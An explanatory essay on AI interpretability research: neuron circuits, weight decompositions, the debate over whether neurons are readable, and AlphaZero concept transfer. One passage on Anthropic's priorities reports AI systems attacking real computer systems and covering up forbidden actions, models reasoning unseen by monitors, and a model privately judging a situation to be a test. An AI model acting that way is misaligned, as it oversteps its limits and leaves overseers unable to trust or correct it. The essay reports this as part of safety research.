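Sparse autoencoders and transcoders both replace part of the model with an approximation. Some researchers have returned to studying the model's own components, and have found that one reason for abandoning neurons as a unit of analysis was based on a flawed comparison.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about eight billion weights, makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should score "does" above "do", although the nearest noun is plural. The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the two scores, kept the most important neurons (the circuit) and set the others to their average activations. They then measured how much of the difference remained. If the whole model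 scores "does" five points above "do" and the circuit alone scores it 4.5 points above, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9, provided that the difference is zero when every neuron is at its average.

Earlier researchers had found in similar experiments that circuits made of neurons were much larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. But they had counted a layer's outputs, which are mixtures of its neurons' activations, as the neurons. When Arora and colleagues measured the activations before the mixing, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's contribution removed the rest of the gap in size. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Removing those neurons also destroyed nearly all of the preference, so the circuit had no important backup elsewhere.

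The 200 neurons account for the choice between two forms of a verb. They don't explain how the model predicts that a verb should come next, since the measure compares only "does" and "do". Arora and colleagues also studied questions like the one about Dallas and found small sets of neurons that represent a step, such as going from a city to its state. Changing those neurons changed the answer. Their trace needed no second network, whereas the original needed a transcoder with 30 million features.

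Bushnaq and colleagues took apart the weights instead of the activations. The weights between two layers form a table of numbers, and their method writes each table as a sum of much simpler ones. Each simple table responds to one pattern in the incoming activations and adds one pattern to the outgoing ones. The method trains the simple tables so that they add up to the original weights but the model needs only a few of them at a time.

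To decide which pieces the model needs for a particular word, the method tests whether every combination of the other pieces can be removed without harming the result. Removing them all at once can hide their effects. If one piece adds 3 to the score for a word and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it. There are too many combinations to try, so the program searches for the most damaging removals and trains the pieces to withstand them.

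Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with 67 million weights, slightly more than AlexNet. They left out the tables that convert words to activations and back. The other weights split into about 10,000 working pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each word or part of a word. Many of the pieces had a recognisable role. For example, two of them together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Some jobs that had been hard to locate in the model involved several attention heads, so researchers who studied one head at a time would have seen only part of each job. Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote by hand a part of the model that predicts words for emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they intended.

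The table shows how well the model predicts text with different sets of pieces. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model did equally well.

| Pieces kept | Typical probability given to the correct next word | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 6.7% | 100% |
| All the pieces | 6.6% | 82% |
| The needed ones, with the rest weakened at random | 5.8% | 27% |
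| Only the needed ones | about 5% | 8–12% |

The 205 pieces therefore describe a noticeably worse model than the original. The decomposition is also fragile. When the program spent 20 steps looking for damaging removals, the model still produced text that was not entirely nonsense. With 160 steps, its predictions no longer resembled the original model's. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition should survive every attack, but they can't yet say exactly how much it should survive.

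### How much of a large model people can explain

Nobody has measured what share of a large language model's behaviour people can explain. The available figures measure different things:

| Method | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing single neurons, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons interpreted | 1.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | London boroughs with a feature | about 60% |
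| Sparse autoencoder, 2024 | GPT-4, one layer | Equivalent share of training | 10% |
| Circuit tracing, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts with a satisfying account | about 25% |
| Circuits of neurons, 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | Preference for the right verb form | nearly 100% |
| Splitting up the weights, 2026 | A small model | Equivalent share of training | 8–27% |

The high figures are for narrow questions, and the low ones are for attempts to cover a whole layer or model. A researcher who picks a simple behaviour in a large model now has a fair chance of finding the parts responsible and showing that they matter, but nobody is close to doing this for everything a model does.

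Very little of this suggests a permanent limit. Most of the failures have ordinary causes, such as a dictionary that was too small or a method that left out attention. The closest thing to a lasting obstacle is the cost of finding rare features, because there may always be more of them than anyone can pay to find.

There is much better evidence that researchers were breaking models into the wrong parts. Arora and colleagues made their circuits 100 times smaller by measuring neurons at a different point, without changing the model. Sparse autoencoders also produce different dictionaries from one training run to the next, as one would expect if their features are partly products of the method. But a better choice of parts has not yet led to a complete account of even the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

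It is harder to tell whether the field just needs more time. Its methods are only a few years old, and researchers have gone from studying a model with 512 neurons to studying commercial chatbots. But they haven't repeated one measurement on the same model every year, which would make progress easier to judge. The two results for the equivalent share of training can't show a trend, because one is for a single layer of GPT-4 and the other is for all of a far smaller model.

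### Anthropic's change of priorities

A complete explanation is no longer the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much of this work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team mainly used to try to understand a model's mechanisms fully by splitting the model into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. Since December 2026, its stated priority has been research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with studies of models at other levels of description.

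One reason is that a complete account has proved difficult, but several others concern urgency. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and Anthropic needs to find out why. The usual way to monitor a model is to read its answers and its written reasoning. Lindsey warns that this may become less effective because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

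The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a language model. One learns to turn activations into a written description, and the other learns to turn the description back into the activations. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the description has to contain much of the same information. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model took a situation to be a test but did not say so.

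A description can help to rebuild the activations and still be misleading as English, because the two copies may come to use a phrase to mean something other than its ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't train the descriptions to be faithful, and they checked the important ones with other methods. The descriptions also cover only what a model represents at a given moment, not how its weights produced that representation or what the model will do with it. The translators are themselves large networks that nobody fully understands. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools on its working models, but the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

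Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it can measure progress on practical tasks. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by one of the researchers behind OpenAI's sparse transformers, defends the older goal. It argues that researchers are still finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to tell why a model does something strange.

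The decisions by Anthropic and Google DeepMind are evidence that a full explanation will not arrive soon, since both teams had good reasons to want one and unusually good access to large models. The decisions are only weak evidence that a full explanation is impossible, because a team that expected to succeed in 20 years would make the same choice if it had to catch a misbehaving model next year.

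## The 2026 claim that most neurons can be read

Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026, seven weeks before Anthropic's team changed its priorities. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a start-up that studies the insides of AI models, had helped convince the field that most neurons were unreadable. In the essay, he said he had been wrong. He calls the 26,000-word essay informal and describes its main idea, that most neurons in modern networks do one main job that people can describe, as a working hypothesis. If so, researchers can study neurons directly and don't need a sparse autoencoder to untangle them first.

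Most researchers had assumed the opposite. As recently as January, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) assumed that neurons in language models commonly respond to several distinct concepts, and presented a team of AI agents designed to explain such neurons. Some people at AI companies greeted Cammarata's essay as a historic discovery, but a commentator quoted in the newsletter thezvi noticed that interpretability researchers were much calmer about it.

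### The neuron for cats and cars

Cammarata began with the InceptionV1 neuron that he and Olah had made famous in *Zoom In*, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He had seen its grid of example pictures hundreds of times, but this time he spent a few seconds asking what they might all have in common, and saw a V shape. A cat's face has this shape, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

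Other pictures support this reading. According to the Hindustan Times, the neuron fires for foxes and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* also lists the nose of a bullet train and reports that round shapes inhibit the neuron. A mere combination of cats and cars would not explain the neuron's response to the corner of a pool table.

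On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. The revised claim explains why the two share a neuron, but a strong activation still doesn't show which of them is in the picture, so the network has to get that from other neurons. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred similar neurons, each of which detects a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share.

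*The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates Cammarata's idea with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin. These seem unrelated until someone notices that Italy produces all of them. A clever person can find something in common between almost any four things, so a unifying description is good evidence only if it also predicts how the neuron will respond to pictures or texts that weren't used to come up with it.

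Cammarata withdrew a second piece of evidence from *Zoom In*. He and Olah had found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to pass its signal to several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, which later neurons could decode. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit with this structure.

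His best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer had made sense to him and his colleagues. He kept the training pictures and the size of the network the same, but added changes that engineers had since devised to help deep layers learn. He could then easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer. A shortage of neurons can't have made the original layer hard to interpret, because the new version had no more of them.

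### Recursive generalization

Cammarata thinks that most neurons with several meanings acquired them through what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron first learns to detect one pattern, then related ones, then patterns related to those. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was small, but the finished neuron might seem to combine two unrelated things to someone who hadn't seen the steps.

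Superposition gives a different reason for the sharing, which is a shortage of neurons. The two ideas lead to different predictions:

| | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| What shares a neuron | Unrelated things that seldom occur together | Things that are similar from the network's point of view |
| How a neuron gains a meaning in training | The new meaning can be unrelated to the old one | The new meaning branches off from the old one |
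| What happens in a smaller network | More unrelated things share each neuron | Each neuron covers a broader concept |

Cammarata tested the last prediction by training the improved InceptionV1 at sizes that differed by a factor of 300, and he could interpret it at every size. A small version might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. He also retrained the original design, followed the least readable neurons he could find, and saw them spread into neighbouring concepts. The evidence for this network favours recursive generalization.

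The evidence from language models relies more on individual cases. In one advanced model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mainly on "pr" but also on strings of apparently random characters and some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the strings, which were web addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" again. Poor tools can thus easily make a neuron look polysemantic, though one example can't establish how often this happens.

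Superposition is still possible. The tiny networks that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 put unrelated features together, and Cammarata still lists superposition as a possible cause, along with bad tools, bad explanations and bad learning. He claims only that superposition is rare enough in real networks for researchers to ignore.

Knowing how a neuron got its meanings also isn't enough to determine which one is present when the neuron fires. A long enough series of small steps can connect almost anything, as in the word game that turns "cat" into "dog" by way of "cot" and "cog". Cammarata responds that researchers should pay less attention to what activates a neuron and more to what the neuron does. He compares neurons to the parts of a program that decide which instructions run next, and asks what each neuron lets through and what it blocks.

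### Counting the readable neurons

The claim that most neurons in language models have one main job is based on two audits. The first examined GPT-2 XL, the model studied in a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata had started. In that project, GPT-4 had to predict each neuron's activations from a written explanation alone, and even by the project's most generous measure, only 1.7% of the neurons were interpreted. In 2026, Cammarata used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons and estimated that about 70% had just one main meaning.

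A random sample of 500 neurons puts the figure within about four percentage points of what the same judgements would give for the whole model. The choice of standard affects the figure much more than sampling error does. The weights of GPT-2 XL have not changed since 2019, so the increase must come from better tools, a more lenient test or both. The 2023 test required an explanation to predict activations accurately, but a neuron can have one main meaning even if nobody can predict exactly how strongly it will fire.

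The second audit concerned Qwen3-32B, a more recent model from Alibaba, and counted neuron poles instead of neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In the simple networks described so far, activations are never negative. In many modern language models, each neuron calculates two weighted sums, passes the first through a gate that is nearly closed when that sum is negative, and multiplies the result by the second. If the gate lets through 2 and the second sum is −1.5, the activation is −3. The neuron then subtracts from the model's running total the same pattern that it would add if its activation were positive.

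Cammarata's team estimated that about 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and the team did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Cammarata calls these audits preliminary. Counting by pole also gives a higher figure than counting by neuron, because a neuron that responds to cooking when positive and to tax law when negative counts as two poles with one job each. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could be unrelated.

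The results also depend on how many of a neuron's weaker activations one includes. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool found that it had some unrelated jobs as well, but the neuron was often just detecting that the word "boat" would come next, which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. When Cammarata's team looked more closely at small sets of neurons and considered only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, which is a weaker standard than having one main job.

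According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but thought that Cammarata's audits defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic. Cammarata accepts that the figures depend on what counts as a single meaning, for instance whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one. He thinks little depends on the exact number, and included one because early readers wanted a rough figure.

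The newsletter thezvi points out that the figures behind the increase from 1.7% to 90% are not directly comparable. They come from different models and tests, and one counts neurons while the other counts poles. The comparison within GPT-2 XL is fairer because the network is the same, but the test differed there too.

### Tests after the essay

Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. On 10 November, Goodfire published a more rigorous study by Cammarata and four co-authors, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Cammarata had written that this paper would give more detail on Kimi K3, a model with trillions of weights, but its main results come from experiments on the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

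Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word through only a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. For each word, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero. The model's loss, which measures the error in its predictions, rose by 2.9%. If a model typically gave the correct next word a probability of 10%, a rise of this size would lower that probability to about 9.4%.

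They then traced which earlier neurons make each neuron fire and which later ones use its output, and grouped the cases in which the neuron does the same job. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second role connected with tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

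Their last set of tests required descriptions to make predictions. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each, and another model then had to use the descriptions without seeing the neurons' real activations:

- It could tell text that made a neuron fire from random text 95% of the time.
- When the researchers switched off a neuron and used the description to simulate its strong activations, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
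- It could write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and parts of words.

The first test is fairly easy because it uses random text. If a neuron really responds to ski resorts, the description "Colorado" will still distinguish many of its texts from a recipe or a football report. Anthropic's experiment with features for the colour green showed how much harder it is to choose between similar descriptions. The other two tests are more demanding because a description has to indicate how strongly the neuron will respond. Both of these tests provide much better evidence than a sensible-looking label.

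The descriptions are most reliable for strong activations, roughly the top 3% and the bottom 3% of a neuron's range. Tigges and colleagues found that these activations have most of the influence on later parts of the model, which is a good reason to study them first. But a description of what a neuron does when it is strongly active may not cover everything it does.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a LessWrong post, is the only work to have repeated the sparsity test on many models, and its result was less clear-cut. The post measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed for each word rose from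 about 14,000 to about 286,000.

The team also found that Goodfire's 7.8% figure leaves out a shared expert, which processes every word and which Tigges and colleagues had left intact. With those neurons included, the Goodfire model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, or 12% if one ranks all of them together. These results concern only how many neurons matter, not whether people can describe them. The inneratom-ai team plans a separate study of the 90% claim.

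On 23 November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working outside Goodfire, published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron didn't mention the name.

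Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's view that neurons often look less coherent than they are. It doesn't settle the disagreement with Nanda, because the neuron for "John" has one effect but still responds to two unrelated subjects. "John" may be a good description for a researcher who wants to know what the model will write next, but a researcher using the neuron to detect password cracking would get false alarms from text about Bible study.

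### What the claim would mean for the limits on understanding

If most neurons are readable, researchers can set aside one of the main reasons to expect a lasting limit. People can use a large network like a reference work only if they can look up one part without untangling all the others, and superposition seemed to rule that out for neurons. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 is a clear case of a supposed property of neural networks turning out to be a fault in one design. GPT-2 XL suggests that better tools can reveal meanings already present in an unchanged network. The design fault and the inadequate tools would both be practical limits, and researchers would already have removed much of them.

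A list of neurons with good labels would still leave most of the model's working unexplained. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, according to *Media Monitor*. That estimate could be right even if most neurons are readable, because a label such as "V shapes" doesn't explain how the weights make the neuron respond to V shapes or what later neurons do with the result. Tigges and colleagues have begun to trace these connections, but Qwen3-32B has roughly 32 billion weights and 1.6 million neurons, or about 20,000 weights for each neuron.

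In his second objection, reported by the Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that people may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. To take a deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Checking for such combinations would be a huge task. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single word form about 41 billion pairs, and a dangerous combination might involve more than two neurons. The proofs by Adolfi and colleagues about the difficulty of finding circuits apply whether or not each neuron has a clear label.

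Cammarata expects a network's size to help interpretation as well as hinder it. Larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, and each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He therefore thinks explaining a whole network may be easier than searching it for something vague such as "deception", which is probably made up of many smaller parts. AI agents would do much of the work. He also suggests that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs, possibly in the near term, but he calls that suggestion highly speculative.

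IBTimes UK reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay with a parable instead of accepting its conclusions. In thezvi's interpretation, he became only slightly less worried about an AI catastrophe.

Neurons are also only one part of a language model. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, considers neurons fairly easy to study but expects researchers to need other methods for attention and for the running total that carries information between a model's layers. For instance, explaining how a model connects a pronoun to a name several sentences earlier would require an account of attention, even if the neurons were well understood.

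Unusual inputs may be harder to explain too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether descriptions of neurons would remain accurate on nonsense, on attempts to get around a model's safety training, and on new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron labelled "Colorado" based on ordinary web pages might behave differently on any of these. Good predictions on ordinary text are weak evidence about such cases, where safety researchers most need explanations.

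Early results on practical uses are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. In another experiment, they helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem only to hide it.

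## Experiments on whether people can learn what a network knows

A correct explanation is of little use to people who can't follow it. Hayek and McGinn argued that some things must be beyond a human mind, but their arguments are hard to test. It is more practical to take a network that has learned more about some subject than any person has, and try to teach people what it learned. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Oxford did this with chess.

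### Finding chess ideas that people lack

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any human player. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that many of its internal patterns correspond to concepts that human players use (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't already have (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

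AlphaZero's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses these suggestions to explore possible continuations. Each search ends with one preferred line of play and several rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept, such as restricting the opponent's pieces, explains the preference. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, one for each activation in a layer. As with a linear probe, multiplying each activation by its number and adding the results gives a score.

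But a probe needs labelled examples, and people can't label examples of a concept they don't know. Schut and colleagues instead looked for a list of multipliers, one per activation, that gave the preferred line a higher score than the rejected ones at every step, or a lower score if the plan was to avoid something. The score is the sum of the activations after each is multiplied. Among the lists that met this condition, they chose the one whose multipliers had the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. The layers in the study had 16,384 activations, but suppose a layer had only three, with values of 4, 1 and 2 on the preferred line and 1, 3 and 2 on a rejected one. Multipliers of 1, 0 and 0 are enough, because they give scores of 4 and 1.

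Many of the resulting concepts were familiar or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues used two filters. The first tested whether a weaker network could learn the concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it to copy the finished version's moves in some of these positions, and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy of the earlier version on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples they give, the copy trained on the concept improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of positions, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero at least 10,000 training steps of self-play. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

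The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They tried to rebuild each concept from the patterns in each set, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 passed both filters. The test of novelty is indirect, because grandmasters may know an idea they rarely get the chance to play.

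### What the grandmasters learned

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a preprint of the same study, names the four grandmasters who took part as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each of them worked on three or four concepts, in three stages:

1. They tried to solve four puzzles for each concept.
2. They studied the same puzzles again, this time with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated.
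3. They tried to solve four new puzzles for each concept.

They never saw a name or a description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The published table lists the last score as 7 of 15, but the percentages fit a denominator of 16. Together, the four solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 46% after it.

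In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which invited Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better game. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't moved. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of the four new ones afterwards.

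Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain, 0.85 puzzles per concept, is statistically significant. A cruder test that considers only the direction of each change gives weaker evidence, because a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time if scores were as likely to fall as to rise. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

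Unlike the network test, the human test also had no comparison group that studied random positions. The lesson may simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with top players, who routinely look for surprising ideas.

It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned, since nobody has put the concepts into words. Schut and colleagues describe the concept with the queen sacrifice as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims. They warn that this description may be incomplete, and admit that it isn't obvious what the concept's examples have in common. As with dogs that fetch toys by name, correct choices don't show exactly what the learner has understood. A player who solves the new puzzles may have learned AlphaZero's concept or a rough substitute, and may not be able to explain it to anyone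 else.

A player who fully grasped a concept would know something about chess, but still wouldn't know how AlphaZero's neurons compute that concept. Some of AlphaZero's strength also can't be taught. It calculates far more continuations than a person can, so it can safely enter complicated positions that a human player should avoid.

### Passing a discovery on

A larger experiment did ask people to put what they had learned into words. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, paid 1,155 people to find profitable routes through diagrams of linked nodes. Each route took ten moves, and each move won or lost points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each, but people tend to avoid losses.

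Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three of the first eight players were machines, which trained on 1,000 diagrams in the time people needed for six. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a machine.

Only one of the 600 players in the all-human groups discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that player. People learned it in all 15 groups that started with machines, and it lasted until the final generation in nine of them. In each generation, about 30% to 50% of the people in these groups described the strategy in writing, although they knew that nobody in the next generation would read the description.

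People can therefore learn, use and explain a strategy they would almost never have found themselves. But this strategy was not hard to understand once found, because it fits into one sentence, "accept losses early to win more later". Brinkmann and colleagues also ran a simulation, in which machines gave people a lasting advantage only if the machines' discoveries were hard to find but not too hard to pass on. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as a system whose knowledge has not yet become human intuition.

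*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) notes that ophthalmologists do no better than guessing when they try to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, a network trained on nearly 1.8 million photographs could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Ophthalmologists have had little reason to learn this skill, so their failure doesn't show that they can't learn it.

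### Physics that no physicist can follow

Mario Krenn, who uses AI to design physics experiments at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists cannot understand, probably in the near future. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*. Krenn finds the prospect unacceptable because he thinks the whole purpose of physics is to understand. But he also thinks tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

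Krenn has seen both outcomes in his own work. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe a computer-designed method from 2017 for entangling photons, or linking their quantum states. People usually need weeks to understand such designs, but they do succeed. More recently, Krenn and two colleagues used AI to design detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding black holes send out. More than a dozen of the designs should in theory be more sensitive than existing ones. After half a year of analysis, the physicists could calculate what the designs would do but couldn't explain why they worked.

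Examining the AI's internals might not have helped, because the physicists were puzzled by the detector, and they already had its complete design. Jonas and Kording were in much the same position with their chip. Half a year is also a short time to study something before declaring it incomprehensible.

Krenn's group already has one tool of the kind he has in mind, a program called Theseus. It draws a quantum experiment as a graph of points and lines, then removes every line that the result doesn't need. People can usually understand the remaining graph immediately. In one case, Krenn and his colleagues saw why a solution for the simplest quantum systems worked, and extended it to more complicated ones without starting again. That meets the philosopher Henk de Regt's test of understanding, that scientists can see roughly what follows from a theory without doing the exact calculation. By this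 test, the physicists don't yet understand the gravitational wave detectors.

Theseus works because these experiments have a short core that remains once the unnecessary parts are removed, but nobody knows whether the detectors have such a core. For harder cases, Krenn and Champion propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain discoveries, answer questions and set exercises, though they knew of no practical attempt to build one. Exercises may also be harder to devise in science than in chess. Newsroom America reports that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably not be satisfied with a method they couldn't fully explain to their peers.

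Some physicists are less worried. In Malone's *AI's black box problem* (2026), David Sutherland of the University of Glasgow thinks being able to reproduce a result is more important than interpreting the model behind it. Admir Greljo of the University of Basel suggests that people could check an AI scientist's work by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions. Both describe ways to check whether an answer is right, which Krenn can already do with his detectors.

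### Explanations that nobody has tried on people

Researchers rarely test whether people can use explanations of AI systems. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched for papers on explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable to people. They found 18,254 papers, of which 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation on people. A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they work, gives the number as 126 (*Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*).

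The true share is probably higher than 0.7%, because the search missed any paper that reported a test on people only in its main text or described one in other words. Suh and colleagues argue that even if they had missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would be only 7%. But they also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, about one in five of which had tested explanations on users.

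Many of the tests were also weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't say how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. In others, students judged tools meant for doctors or pilots. Many papers only asked people whether they found the system explainable, or compared its explanation with an obviously bad one.

The lack of testing weakens the claims of both optimists and pessimists. Optimists who say that a method makes a network understandable usually can't point to a person who understood it, and pessimists who say that people can't understand networks can't cite thousands of failures, because in most cases nobody tried. The existing tests offer the pessimists some support. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) reports that popular general-purpose methods did not help people make better decisions in the situations for which researchers had developed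 them. That counts against those methods, but explanations of a network's actual mechanism might do better.

### Who has to understand

Mathematicians have long had to deal with proofs that nobody can read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to determine whether whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that the three numbers in an equation like 3² + 4² = 5² never all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes.

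No one will ever read the proof, but people can understand the question, how the three mathematicians translated it into logic, and the fairly simple program that checks each step, so they have excellent reasons to believe the result. They still don't know why the limit is 7,825, except that a computer ruled out every colouring.

Some explanations of networks are similar. The proofs by Gross and colleagues guarantee a network's accuracy, and a person can know exactly what the guarantee means without following every calculation. A description such as "this neuron is about Colorado" has no such checker. In the recent AI-assisted audits of neurons, another language model had to judge or use the descriptions, and people don't fully understand that model either. But people can still check its conclusions by switching off a neuron and seeing whether the output changes as the description predicts.

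An explanation that only an AI system can check may or may not count as understanding, depending on who is supposed to understand it. One person can understand the whole method of the network that adds numbers on a clock. Nobody could hold a complete account of a large language model in mind, but a community might divide it among its members. Mathematicians did this when they classified the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra. About 100 of them wrote more than 10,000 pages, which hardly anyone has read in full. Each part had authors who understood it, and other people could question them and see how that part fitted with the rest.

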